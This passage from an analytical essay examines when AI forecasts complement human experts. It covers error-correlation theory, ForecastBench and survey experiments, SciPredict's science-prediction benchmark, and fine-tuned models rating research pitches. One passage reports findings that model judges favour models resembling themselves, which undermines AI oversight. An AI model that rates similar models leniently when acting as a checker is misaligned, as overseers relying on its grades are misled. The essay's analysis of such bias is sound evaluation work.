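In the last row, the very high correlation makes the weaker forecast useful again. At 0.9, the weaker forecaster makes nearly the same errors as the better one, but larger. If the better forecaster predicts 8 and the weaker one 10, both are probably too high, and the best estimate is about 6.7. But this correction depends on knowing the correlation. If it is actually 0.5, a weight of −0.64 on the weaker forecast gives an error variance of about 2, twice that of the better forecaster alone.

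### When the model's quality is unknown

Byun and Wilder study what a decision maker can safely do without knowing how accurate the model's forecasts are. The first section gave their condition. Its derivation shows why a model that resembles the expert must meet a higher standard.

Call the truth θ, the expert's forecast φH and the model's forecast φAI, all measured as differences from their averages. Byun and Wilder first rescale the expert's forecast so that φH is the best prediction of θ from the expert's answer alone. They then add the model's forecast with some weight b, which gives φH + bφAI. The mean squared error changes by

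b² Var(φAI) − 2b Cov(θ − φH, φAI)

Here θ − φH is the expert's error. A small positive weight on the model helps if the model's forecasts tend to be higher on items where the expert's were too low, which makes the covariance positive.

That covariance equals Cov(θ, φAI) − Cov(φH, φAI). The two forecasts can move together because both follow the truth or because they contain the same noise. Separating these gives

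Cov(φH, φAI) = Cov(θ, φAI) × Var(φH)/Var(θ) + Cov(φH, φAI | θ)

The last term is the covariance between the forecasts among items with the same true value, so it contains only shared noise. Because of the rescaling, 1 − Var(φH)/Var(θ) equals Var(φH | θ)/Var(φH), the share of the variance in the expert's forecasts that is noise. Substituting both gives

Cov(θ − φH, φAI) = Cov(θ, φAI) × Var(φH | θ)/Var(φH) − Cov(φH, φAI | θ)

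The decision maker doesn't know Cov(θ, φAI), but may be willing to assume that it is at least δ. Let γ be the largest value that the shared noise, Cov(φH, φAI | θ), could then have. In the worst case the right-hand side is

κ = δ × Var(φH | θ)/Var(φH) − γ

Some positive weight is guaranteed to reduce error only if κ is positive, that is, if γ < δ × Var(φH | θ)/Var(φH). The safest weight, κ/Var(φAI), reduces error by at least κ²/Var(φAI).

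For example, let the expert's error be 1, δ be 0.5, the noise share be 0.5 and the variance of the model's forecasts be 1:

| Worst-case shared noise γ | Guaranteed reduction | Error after adding the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | at most 0.9375 |
| 0.1 | 0.0225 | at most 0.9775 |
| 0.25 | 0 | no guarantee below 1 |

Byun and Wilder assume that the decision maker knows Cov(φH, φAI), which can be measured without experiments. The condition then simplifies to Cov(φH, φAI) < δ, so the model must be certain to follow the truth more closely than it follows the expert. The covariance between the forecasts is 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5 in the table's three rows, and the guarantee disappears when this covariance reaches δ.

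This requirement can be hard to meet. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, Byun and Wilder's cautious rule beat the expert only when the expert's forecasts were noisier than the model's.

They also extend the result to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an experiment is worth running. The expert would run it if the chance of a large enough effect justified the cost. The combined rule overrides the expert only when a deliberately pessimistic calculation still favours doing so. The same κ determines how often the rule can safely override the expert.

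### What Byun and Wilder found in real forecasts

Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations in two sets of forecasts. One came from ForecastBench, an ongoing competition in which AI systems and people forecast events. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms and others from templates applied to economic, conflict and other data series, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains. Byun and Wilder took 181 questions that expert forecasters had answered and had GPT-5 answer them too.

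For survey experiments, Byun and Wilder used 43 studies from Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a US programme that runs such experiments for academics. Hewitt and colleagues had already collected human forecasts for these studies. Byun and Wilder used the smaller GPT-5-mini as the model.

| | Event questions | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, expert or human with model | 0.963 | 0.216 |
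| Mean squared error, human forecasts | 0.514 | 0.0104 |
| Mean squared error, model forecasts | 0.451 | 0.0285 |
| Human forecasts after recalibration | 0.154 | 0.00524 |
| Recalibrated human forecasts plus the model | 0.154 | 0.00510 |

Recalibration means rescaling the human forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible. In the survey experiments, this alone halved the human error, and adding the model reduced the remaining error by 2.7%. On the event questions, adding the model left the error unchanged to three decimal places.

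This result is less favourable than that of Hewitt and colleagues, perhaps because the model was weaker. In the prompts they print, Byun and Wilder ask the model directly for a forecast, whereas Hewitt and colleagues built their forecasts from simulated respondents. The table shows that the combination improved slightly on the human forecasts, but it does not include a recalibrated version of the model alone, so we cannot tell whether the combination beat the best that the model could have done.

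Byun and Wilder tried several prompts meant to make the model err differently from people. In different prompts, they told it to estimate the human error and correct for it, to reason differently from its own first attempt or from a human's written reasoning, or to ignore the background information. Most barely changed the correlation, but asking for a direct correction on the event questions raised it to 0.995. The correlation became negative in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset.

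That one success came from the crudest prompt, a request for an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. On the survey experiments, it changed the error correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's own error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell to 0.00490, 6.5% below that of the recalibrated human forecast. However, this was the best of four prompts tested on only 43 studies, with no margins of error, so the improvement may be due to chance.

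Even a real gain might not carry over to new topics. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the human and model forecasts on all topics but one, then tested them on the omitted topic. For experiments on immigration attitudes, the error was about six times as large as with weights fitted on that topic itself. For gender norms, it was slightly smaller than with the topic's own weights. Chance could explain much of this variation because there were so few studies per topic, but researchers still have little reason to assume that weights from another field will work in theirs.

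### Two forecasters who always say 50%

Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if they share no mistaken beliefs about the events. If both answer 50% to every question, both are 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated. The error correlation of 0.963 between GPT-5 and the experts therefore doesn't by itself show that GPT-5 repeats nearly all of their mistakes.

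This problem affects all yes-or-no questions. If error means truth minus forecast, everyone's error is positive when the event happens and negative when it doesn't, unless they were certain and right. Two forecasters' errors therefore have the same sign, so a high correlation is almost automatic.

Byun and Wilder define error as truth minus forecast in their proofs and prompts, and they don't describe another definition for the published correlations. But their condition depends on the shared noise among items with the same true value. This noise is zero for the two forecasters who always answer 50%, because their forecasts never vary.

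To see how large the inflation can be, suppose that half of all events happen and that two equally good forecasters have completely independent noise:

| Average forecast if the event happens | Average forecast if it doesn't | Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation of truth minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 10 points | 0.94 |
| 70% | 30% | 15 points | 0.80 |
| 80% | 20% | 20 points | 0.50 |

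The correlation that matters for the theory is zero in every row. The two cautious forecasters in the top row look almost identical only because neither has much information about what will happen.

The ForecastBench figures have a second problem. The table gives a mean squared error of 0.514 for the experts and 0.451 for GPT-5, but always answering 50% would give 0.25. Expert forecasters should not have twice the error of that strategy. Even more surprisingly, GPT-5's error fell to 0.216 when the prompt asked it for an unreasonable prediction.

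Byun and Wilder don't explain this. The outcomes may have been reversed in the data, with "yes" recorded as "no". A forecaster who gives the correct outcome a 75% chance on 85% of questions has an error of 0.14, which becomes 0.49 if the outcomes are reversed. Reversal would also explain why an unreasonable prediction did better. Other faults in the data might produce the same pattern, so this is a conjecture.

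Reversed outcomes would also inflate the correlation. For example, two forecasters might seem, after the reversal, to give 30% on average to events that happen and 70% to events that don't, with noise of 14 percentage points. Each would have a mean squared error of 0.51, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though their noise is independent. These are almost exactly the published figures.

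The lack of a gain on the event questions could then also be an artefact. In the simulations, Byun and Wilder's rule discards a model's forecasts when they seem to point the wrong way. If they used the same rule here, reversed outcomes could have led it to discard GPT-5's forecasts altogether. Until someone explains the raw errors, the ForecastBench result is poor evidence that models repeat experts' errors.

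The survey figure of 0.216 is more believable, but it may also be too high. If people and the model both exaggerate effects, this shared mistake will correlate their errors, but rescaling the forecasts removes it. Suppose two forecasters double every true effect on average, and each has independent noise with three times the variance of the true effects. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.25. If one forecaster exaggerated effects and the other understated them, the correlation would be biased downward instead.

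Errors in the experiments add some correlation too. An experiment measures the true effect imprecisely, and when the measured effect is too high, every forecast looks too low. With 850 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the effect is about 0.05 standard deviations. Larger experiments would reduce this part of the correlation even if the forecasts stayed the same.

A better check for yes-or-no questions would compare the expert's and the model's forecasts separately among events that happened and events that didn't. If the model's forecasts are unusually high where the expert's are, in both groups, the two share noise. For effect sizes, it would help to correlate the errors after recalibrating both forecasters. The most direct test is still whether adding the model improves forecasts on new items, and in the survey data it improved them only slightly.

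### When models catch up with the best forecasters

Event forecasting has changed quickly since people answered the ForecastBench questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first AI win in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest covering a wide range of events.

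For a given error correlation, combining two forecasters' predictions should help most when the forecasters are equally accurate. If both have an error variance of 1, the best weights are equal and the combined variance is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Combining them removes a quarter of the variance when ρ is 0.5 and a twentieth when ρ is 0.9.

A leaderboard can't show how large that correlation is. The superforecasters on ForecastBench last made predictions in 2024, and the institute compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges grows less reliable over time. Measuring the gain from combining human and model forecasts would require people and models to answer the same questions at the same time. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026.

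Some systems may also use human forecasts. Cassi's system searches for up-to-date information before forecasting. If a system like this finds a prediction market's current price, it gets a good human forecast along with any error in that price. That could make the system more accurate and reduce what a human forecaster could add.

Skill at forecasting events may not transfer to predicting experiments. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the open challenges for AI. Predicting an experiment's result is similar because the forecaster must estimate how an outcome would differ between two conditions.

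### Errors that models share with each other

Adding a second model can be a cheaper alternative to using experts, but it helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. On BrainBench, the models largely had difficulty with the same items.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

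Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, however different they are. They found that more capable models still made more similar mistakes after this correction, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This bias is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another.

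Some of this similarity could come from faulty questions. If a test's answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will appear to make the same mistake, and such questions make up a growing share of models' apparent errors as the models improve. Experts who know the right answer would also be marked wrong, so checking the answer key and then comparing models with experts on the same questions would help to separate faults in the test from errors that only the models make.

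## Predicting physics, chemistry and biology experiments: experts who know what is predictable

BrainBench gave test-takers two possible results to choose between, but most laboratory experiments are more open-ended. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models and a group of scientists to predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Both groups were wrong about four times in five. But the scientists seemed able to tell which results were predictable, and the models also did better on those questions.

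### What the questions look like

SciPredict has 405 questions, half of them in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. Each comes from a paper that first appeared online after March 31, 2025, so that the models wouldn't have seen it in training, and the models couldn't search the web. Most of the team works at Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers. Scale AI recruited scientists, who spent about 7,400 hours writing and checking the questions.

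One question is about monkeys. Researchers tested 23 white-faced capuchins and 20 brown capuchins, in three groups of each species. To measure social tolerance, they scattered pieces of apple over a small area and recorded how many animals fed there together. To measure problem-solving, they gave the monkeys three puzzle boxes with food inside, which took between one and three steps to open. The question asks which result is most likely:

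- Both species show the same tolerance and problem-solving.
- White-faced capuchins score highest on both.
- White-faced capuchins score lowest on both.
- White-faced capuchins are the more tolerant species but the worse problem-solvers.

The third is correct. In a second round, test-takers also saw background facts that the question's author had collected. For this question, those facts included that brown capuchins use tools and tolerate other animals close by while foraging, which makes the answer fairly easy to guess.

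Other questions have no answer options. Some require a number, which must fall within a range that the question writer set. For a question about how far the output of an optical device drifts in 16 minutes, any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels counts as correct. The original paper gave no margin of error, so the question writer allowed 0.8 decibels either way. The free-form questions require a description of the result, and an answer must meet every criterion on a list to count as correct. A question about fear in mice has seven criteria.

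### Models and experts were about equally accurate

The experts who took the test had not written the questions. Three-quarters had doctorates. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 39 people, and the counts imply that one expert answered each question, so each person would have answered about ten.

Sehwag and colleagues say they matched the questions to each expert's area of active research, but their list includes looser matches. The experts on optics questions included one whose subfield was zoology, and those on genetics questions included one from oceanography. As with BrainBench, the results may therefore underestimate how well specialists can do.

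This is how often the experts and the two best models were right without the background facts:

| | Questions | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 162 | 26.5% | 36.2% | 33.5% |
| Free-form | 131 | 22.1% | 22.4% | 17.8% |
| Numerical | 112 | 8.9% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| All | 405 | 20.2% | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The multiple-choice questions had three or four options, so the experts did about as well as random guessing. The question writers had tried to make the wrong options plausible to a scientist, and they seem to have succeeded.

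The 15 models' accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 25.3% and averaged 19.5%, slightly below the experts'. Gemini 3 Pro's five-point lead over the experts is only weak evidence that it predicts better than they do, because it was the best of 15 models and the margin of error is about as large as the lead. The background facts raised the models' accuracy by about three points on average but hardly helped the experts, who went from 82 right answers to 85.

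### Which results can anyone predict?

Test-takers also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in each answer, the difficulty of the question, and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. This last rating, which I'll call predictability, produced the most striking result in the study.

| Expert's predictability rating | Questions | Expert right | Claude Opus 4.5 right |
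|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 65 | 2 (3%) | 12% |
| 2 | 135 | 8 (6%) | 19% |
| 3 | 49 | 6 (12%) | 15% |
| 4 | 107 | 29 (27%) | 27% |
| 5 (highest) | 49 | 37 (76%) | 48% |

Sehwag and colleagues summarise this as a rise from about 5% to about 80%. The 80% comes from the round with background facts, in which the experts got 39 of the 49 most predictable questions right. The 5% is a loose rounding of 2 out of 65 (about 3%), although it is exact for the two lowest ratings combined (10 out of 200). Because the top group had only 49 questions, the true accuracy for that group in the first round could plausibly be between 62% and 85%.

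The last column is the most relevant to complementarity. Claude was about four times as likely to be right on the questions the experts rated most predictable as on those they rated least predictable, even though the experts never saw its answers. All 15 models scored well above their own averages on the 49 questions rated most predictable, with accuracies from 28% to 48%. So the ratings seem to reflect something about the questions, not only what a particular expert knew.

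### Predictability ratings and confidence

The lay summary of *SciPredict* for ICML, a machine learning conference, says that models report similar confidence whether they are right or wrong, while experts have good instincts about which questions they can answer. The claim about experts holds for their predictability ratings, but much less for their confidence. They were right on 6 of the 50 answers they were least confident in (12%) and 6 of the 20 they were most confident in (30%).

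The published counts are enough to compare these ratings on the measure of discrimination from the first section, where a useless rating scores 50%. A tie in ratings between a right and a wrong answer counts as half. The figures for models are approximate because the paper averages three runs of each model.

| Rating | Whose answers it sorts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's predictability rating | Expert's | 83% |
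| Expert's confidence | Expert's | 62% |
| GPT-5.2's confidence | GPT-5.2's | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's confidence | Claude's | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro's confidence | Gemini's | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's predictability rating | Claude's | 53% |
| Expert's predictability rating | Claude's | 64% |

The experts' confidence was only slightly more informative than GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 was right 8% of the time when it rated its confidence 2 out of 5, and 24% of the time when it rated it 4. Part of this difference arises because it was less confident on numerical questions, which are harder. Even so, Sehwag and colleagues overstate their case when they describe the models as about 20% accurate regardless of confidence.

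The last two rows compare two ways of guessing where Claude will be right. The expert's rating was clearly better than Claude's own.

### Can the experts' ratings be trusted?

The experts' predictability ratings were much more informative than their confidence, which is odd because someone who thinks a result is very predictable should usually be confident of having predicted it. But the experts gave only 20 answers the highest confidence in the first round, so at least 29 of the 49 questions with the highest predictability rating had a less confident answer.

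One possible reason is that the experts rated predictability after they had thought about the question twice and seen the background facts. They apparently rated it only once, since the counts at each level are the same with and without the background facts, and the published example lists this rating after both answers. A rating from someone who has only glanced at a proposed experiment might be much less accurate.

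The experts may also have looked things up. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search for the models but don't mention any similar restriction for the experts. In the one expert response they print, about particle collisions, the expert cites figures by number from earlier papers, so they probably had those papers at hand. Scientists work this way in practice, but it makes the comparison with the models uneven. The problem would be worse if some experts found the paper that reported the result and then rated the question very predictable.

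This can't be the whole explanation, because the models had no web search and still did better on the same questions. But it could explain part of the jump in the experts' accuracy from 27% at the second-highest rating to 76% at the highest.

A few very good experts who gave high ratings could also account for much of the pattern. Each of the 39 experts answered about ten questions, so a handful of them could have supplied most of the 37 right answers. The ratings would then partly reflect which experts were good rather than which questions each expert could answer. The paper doesn't break the results down by person.

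Experts don't always have this kind of insight either: the next section includes experts whose confidence carried no information about their accuracy.

### Dividing the work

If the ratings hold up, they suggest that the expert could identify which questions can be answered and the model could help to answer them. This would be a form of selective prediction, which normally means accepting a model's answers only where its own confidence passes a threshold, but with the expert's rating in place of the model's confidence. Accepting Claude's answers only on the 49 questions with the top rating would raise its accuracy from 23% to 48%, and the other 356 questions would need an experiment.

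Sehwag and colleagues didn't test this rule or any other way of combining experts with models. The workflow they sketch starts with the model, which picks out promising experiments for researchers to review. Their data suggest that starting with the expert may be better.

But leaving the answers to Claude would have lowered accuracy on the 49 most predictable questions, of which the experts got 37 right and Claude about 23. An expert who has already worked out an answer to one of these questions should usually keep it. Claude was more useful on the other 356, where it was right 20% of the time and the experts 13%.

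The published counts are enough to work out what would happen if the expert answered the 49 questions and the most accurate model answered the rest:

| Who answers | Right out of 405 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert on every question | 82 | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro on every question | 102 | 25.3% |
| Expert on the 49, Gemini 3 Pro on the rest | 119 | 29.4% |

This is complementarity, with a gain of about four percentage points over the better of the two. The gain is about the same with the background facts, with accuracy rising from 27.3% to 31.3%. It is too large to be explained by chance alone, but the cut-off was chosen after the results were seen, and the gain would shrink if some experts had looked up the answers.

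The gain also has limited practical use. Gemini was right on only 23% of the questions left to it, and few scientists would skip an experiment at that accuracy. Most of the value comes from knowing which 49 predictions to take seriously.

Claude might still help on those 49 questions by catching some of the expert's 12 mistakes. If its right answers were spread evenly over the 49, it would be right on five or six of the 12. The paper doesn't report which questions the expert and Claude each got right, so we don't know how many of the 12 Claude got right, or whether anyone could have told when to believe it.

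For the same reason, we don't know how much their errors overlap. Both did better on questions with higher predictability ratings, which alone would make them fail together more often than chance. If nothing else linked their errors, at least one of them would be right on about 147 of the 405 questions, an either-correct upper bound of 36%.

### What a proper test would need

A test of this division of labour would need new papers and experts who can't search for the results. The experts should rate each question's predictability before they try to answer it, and the researchers should fix the cut-off for selecting questions in advance. The researchers could then compare the model's accuracy on the questions the experts select with its accuracy on an equal number selected by its own confidence. Having some experts answer the selected questions too would show whether the model should answer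 them or leave them to experts.

At least two experts should rate each question, to show whether they agree about what is predictable. The researchers should also record how long the ratings take. If rating a question takes as long as answering it, the expert might as well answer it. It would also be worth training a model to imitate the experts' ratings, because if that worked, the division of labour might not need an expert for each new question.

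### Stated confidence and token probabilities

SciPredict measures only the confidence that models state when asked. Sehwag and colleagues chose this measure because token probabilities may not reflect how certain a model is of a whole claim and are unavailable for many commercial models.

However, stated confidence may leave out information that the model has. On BrainBench, confidence based on perplexity did separate right answers from wrong ones. The models tested in SciPredict also used so little of the five-point scale that their ratings could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2 rated its confidence as 4 on 318 of the 405 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro almost always gave a 4 or a 5.

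Some of the models, such as Llama 3.3, are openly available, so researchers could compare the probabilities these models assign to the options in each multiple-choice question. For commercial models, researchers could ask the same question many times and check how often the answer changes. SciPredict shows that models are poor at stating their confidence, but their uncertainty may still be measurable with these methods, which no one has tried yet.

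### Grading by a model

Gemini 3 Pro graded the free-form answers, about a third of the total. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, so this grading could have favoured Gemini. But it probably didn't create Gemini's lead, which came mostly from multiple-choice questions, where grading needs no judgment. On free-form questions, Gemini did no better than the experts.

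Sehwag and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5.2 and found no significant difference in accuracy. That makes simple favouritism less likely, but both models could still misgrade the same answers. A check against human graders would be more convincing.

### Newer models

The models in the study are no longer the best available. In April 2026, the public leaderboard, Scale AI's *SciPredict*, listed only the study's 15 models. Newer models would probably score higher. Accuracy across the 15 models correlated with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard questions, but too weakly (0.46) to predict how much higher. The existing questions may also no longer be a fair test, since newer models could have been trained on the 2025 papers.

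If a better model were right on more than 76% of the most predictable questions, experts' answers would matter less on those questions, and their predictability ratings might be their main contribution.

Some evidence shows whether newer models recognise the limits of what they know, but it concerns facts, not predictions. AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions that models may decline to answer. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

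The most knowledgeable models are not the least likely to guess. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (67%), but its hallucination rate was not among the three lowest. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate at 1%, and the next two were 12% and 13%.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate also doesn't count the questions a cautious model declined but would have answered correctly, which matters to anyone deciding when to rely on it.

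Recalling facts also differs from predicting results. Sehwag and colleagues turned SciPredict's background facts into questions, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 94% of them correctly. Even when given those facts, it predicted only 27% of the experimental results correctly. A model that declines factual questions it can't answer may therefore still fail to recognise experiments it can't predict. Testing newer models on new SciPredict questions would show whether this happens.

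## Judging research ideas: fine-tuned models and journal editors

An experiment shows whose prediction was right, but no comparable test shows whether a research idea was worth pursuing, so anyone comparing how well models and experts judge ideas has to choose a proxy for the right answer. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the prestige of the journal that published the work. Models trained on past publications in management research matched new ideas to the right tier of journals much more often than journal editors did. The editors were sometimes right where the models were wrong, but the editors' confidence was almost no help in identifying those cases.

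### From published papers to pitches

The management test uses 120 articles published after June 30, 2025. A language model condensed each one into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that gives the research question, the gap in earlier work, the general approach and the claimed contribution. The pitches omit journal and author names, detailed methods and full results.

Gong and colleagues sorted management journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited) and took 30 articles from each. The top tier includes the *Academy of Management Journal*, and the bottom tier includes the *Journal of Managerial Psychology*. The task was to read a pitch and name its tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

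Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four models, two from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on 4,479 pitches from other articles. All four were older than the test articles, and the training cost less than $300 in total. It adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

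Here N is the number of training pitches, and p is the probability the model assigns to the correct tier yᵢ given pitch xᵢ. For a new pitch, the model assigns a probability to each tier. Its answer is the tier with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Eleven general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same pitches without this training. Forty-eight editors and editorial board members of leading management journals each judged eight of the pitches, and 174 doctoral students and postdocs each judged about 15. The models and people all used the same criteria for novelty and usefulness.

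| Judge | Right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| General-purpose models, average of 11 | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |
| Two fine-tuned models, averaged | 60.8% |

The majority-vote results exclude ties, which removed 31 pitches for the editors and 17 for the junior researchers. Larger panels probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since the junior researchers' accuracy stopped improving at about ten judges per pitch.

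### Ranking ideas and drawing lines

Some of the gap comes from where people drew the lines between tiers. The criteria left out the fact that each tier held a quarter of the pitches, and the editors' majority vote put only 8 of 89 in the top tier. The leading journals accept between 4% and 10% of submissions, so their editors have good reason to give few top ratings. The fine-tuned models had learned the proportions from training data in which the four tiers were about equally common.

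The editors also agreed more about the order of the pitches than about their tiers. Their agreement was 0.05 for choosing the same tier and 0.31 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. On both measures, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Comparing two pitches avoids having to decide where one tier ends and the next begins. On 300 pairs from different tiers, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 picked the pitch from the better journal 84.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.2, 76.0% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, and 50% for guessing. General-purpose models are therefore reasonably good at picking which of two ideas ended up in the better journal, even though they are hardly better than chance at naming an idea's tier. Gong and colleagues didn't give people the pairs, so we don't know how much of the editors' disadvantage would remain.

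### Whose confidence meant something?

Gong and colleagues repeated the training and testing in seven other social sciences, including economics, psychology and sociology, with 200 test pitches in each. Across all eight fields, the most confident tenth of the fine-tuned models' predictions was right 94.6% of the time on average, which makes selective prediction (using only the high-confidence predictions) possible.

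In management, the most confident tenth is only 12 pitches. The fine-tuned models got all 12 right, but the published percentages imply that they got only four of the next eight. On the other 100 pitches, the average of two models was right about 57% of the time. Confidence therefore identified a small group of very reliable answers, but it may not have been a good guide to accuracy on the rest.

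The editors rated their confidence from 1 to 5, but these ratings barely correlated with their accuracy (Spearman correlation of 0.056). Career stage and familiarity with the topic didn't predict accuracy either. The experts in *SciPredict* did better when rating which results were predictable, but the editors gave no such ratings.

The 0.056 figure comes from pooling the ratings of 48 people, who may use the scale differently. If one editor's 3 means the same as another's 5, pooling could hide a relationship that exists within each person's ratings. Eight pitches per editor is too little data to say much about individuals. A rule for combining answers would have the same difficulty, because it would have to account for how each editor uses the scale.

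### The 89 pitches

To see how far the errors overlapped, Gong and colleagues compared the editors' majority vote with the average of two fine-tuned models, which I'll simply call the model. The comparison covers the 89 pitches on which the editors' vote wasn't tied:

| | Editors right | Editors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 24 | 32 |
| **Model wrong** | 13 | 20 |

The model was right on 56 pitches (62.9%) and the editors on 37 (41.6%). If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 56 × 37 / 89 = 23 pitches, almost exactly the 24 observed. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to right and wrong answers, is

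φ = (24 × 20 − 32 × 13) / √(56 × 33 × 37 × 52) ≈ 0.03

So the errors were almost unrelated in this sample, though 89 pitches can't rule out a true correlation of 0.2 in either direction.

At least one of the two was right on 69 pitches, so 77.5% is the upper bound on the accuracy of choosing between their answers. This is 14.6 percentage points above the model alone. Gong and colleagues describe this as substantial complementary signal, but they also point out that it doesn't provide a rule for choosing between the answers.

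Most of those 14.6 points would appear even if the editors were guessing. Someone who picked tiers at random would be right on about a quarter of the model's 33 mistakes, or eight pitches. That would put the upper bound at about 72%, but there would be no way to achieve any of the gain over the model alone. The editors were right on 13 of the 33, about five more than expected from guessing, and with numbers this small even those five could be luck.

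Reaching 77.5% would require following the editors on all 13 pitches where only they were right and on none of the 32 where only the model was right. Someone who followed the editors on half of each group would gain 6.5 correct judgments and lose 16, compared with always following the model.

### Should the uncertain pitches go to editors?

Gong and colleagues propose accepting the model's confident predictions and sending the uncertain ones to people. This raises accuracy only if the people are more accurate than the model on the pitches they receive.

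The paper doesn't report how accurate the editors were on the pitches the model was unsure about. Anyone with each pitch's model prediction and human ratings could easily calculate this. An earlier version of the paper said that both would be released, but the current description of the data package mentions only the predictions.

The published totals suggest that the editors would usually do worse than the model. They were right on 43% of the pitches the model got right (24 of 56) and 39% of those it got wrong (13 of 33). Since their accuracy hardly depended on whether the model was right, it probably didn't depend much on whether the model was confident. If the editors are right about 40% of the time however confident the model is, they should take over only where the model's accuracy is below 40%.

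The model's accuracy seems to fall as low as the editors' on few pitches. If a journal accepted the model's 20 most confident predictions, 16 of which were right, and gave the other 100 pitches to editors who are right 41.6% of the time, overall accuracy would be 48%. It would be 60.8% if the model judged all 120.

Disagreement between models is a better guide to where editors might help. When all four fine-tuned models gave the same answer, they were right a little over 70% of the time. But on 23 of the 120 pitches, no more than two of them agreed, and accuracy was 34.8%. If editors were right 41.6% of the time on those 23, using their answers instead would add one or two correct answers and raise overall accuracy by just over a percentage point. This gain would count as complementarity, but a study of this size couldn't detect it.

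These editors worked from short summaries, and the typical editor took about 15 minutes to judge all eight pitches. An editor with an afternoon to read the full manuscript might do much better on the uncertain cases, though a model could also be given the manuscript.

### Using the editors' vote as evidence

Instead of handing pitches over completely, a combination rule could use the editors' vote to adjust the model's probabilities. The published accuracy figures for each tier are detailed enough to show how informative each kind of vote was:

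| Editors' majority vote | Pitches | Right | How much likelier this vote was when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 8 | 5 | 5.1 times |
| Strong | 35 | 13 | 1.8 times |
| Fair | 36 | 13 | 1.4 times |
| Limited | 10 | 6 | 5.2 times |

The last column compares how often the editors voted for a tier when the pitch was in that tier with how often they voted for it when the pitch was in another. For example, they voted "exceptional" on 5 of the 22 exceptional pitches (23%) and 3 of the other 67 (4%).

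The tier the editors choose, rather than their confidence, therefore helps show when they are worth listening to. But they were right on only 11 of their 18 votes for the top or bottom tier (61%), about the same as the model's overall accuracy, so following them whenever they chose one of those tiers would probably gain little.

The editors' vote can still change the answer when the model's top two probabilities are close. Suppose the model gives 40% to strong and 35% to fair, and the editors vote fair. They voted fair on 52% of the fair pitches and 36% of the others. Multiplying each probability by the matching voting rate gives 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.14 for strong and 0.35 × 0.52 = 0.18 for fair, so fair becomes the better answer.

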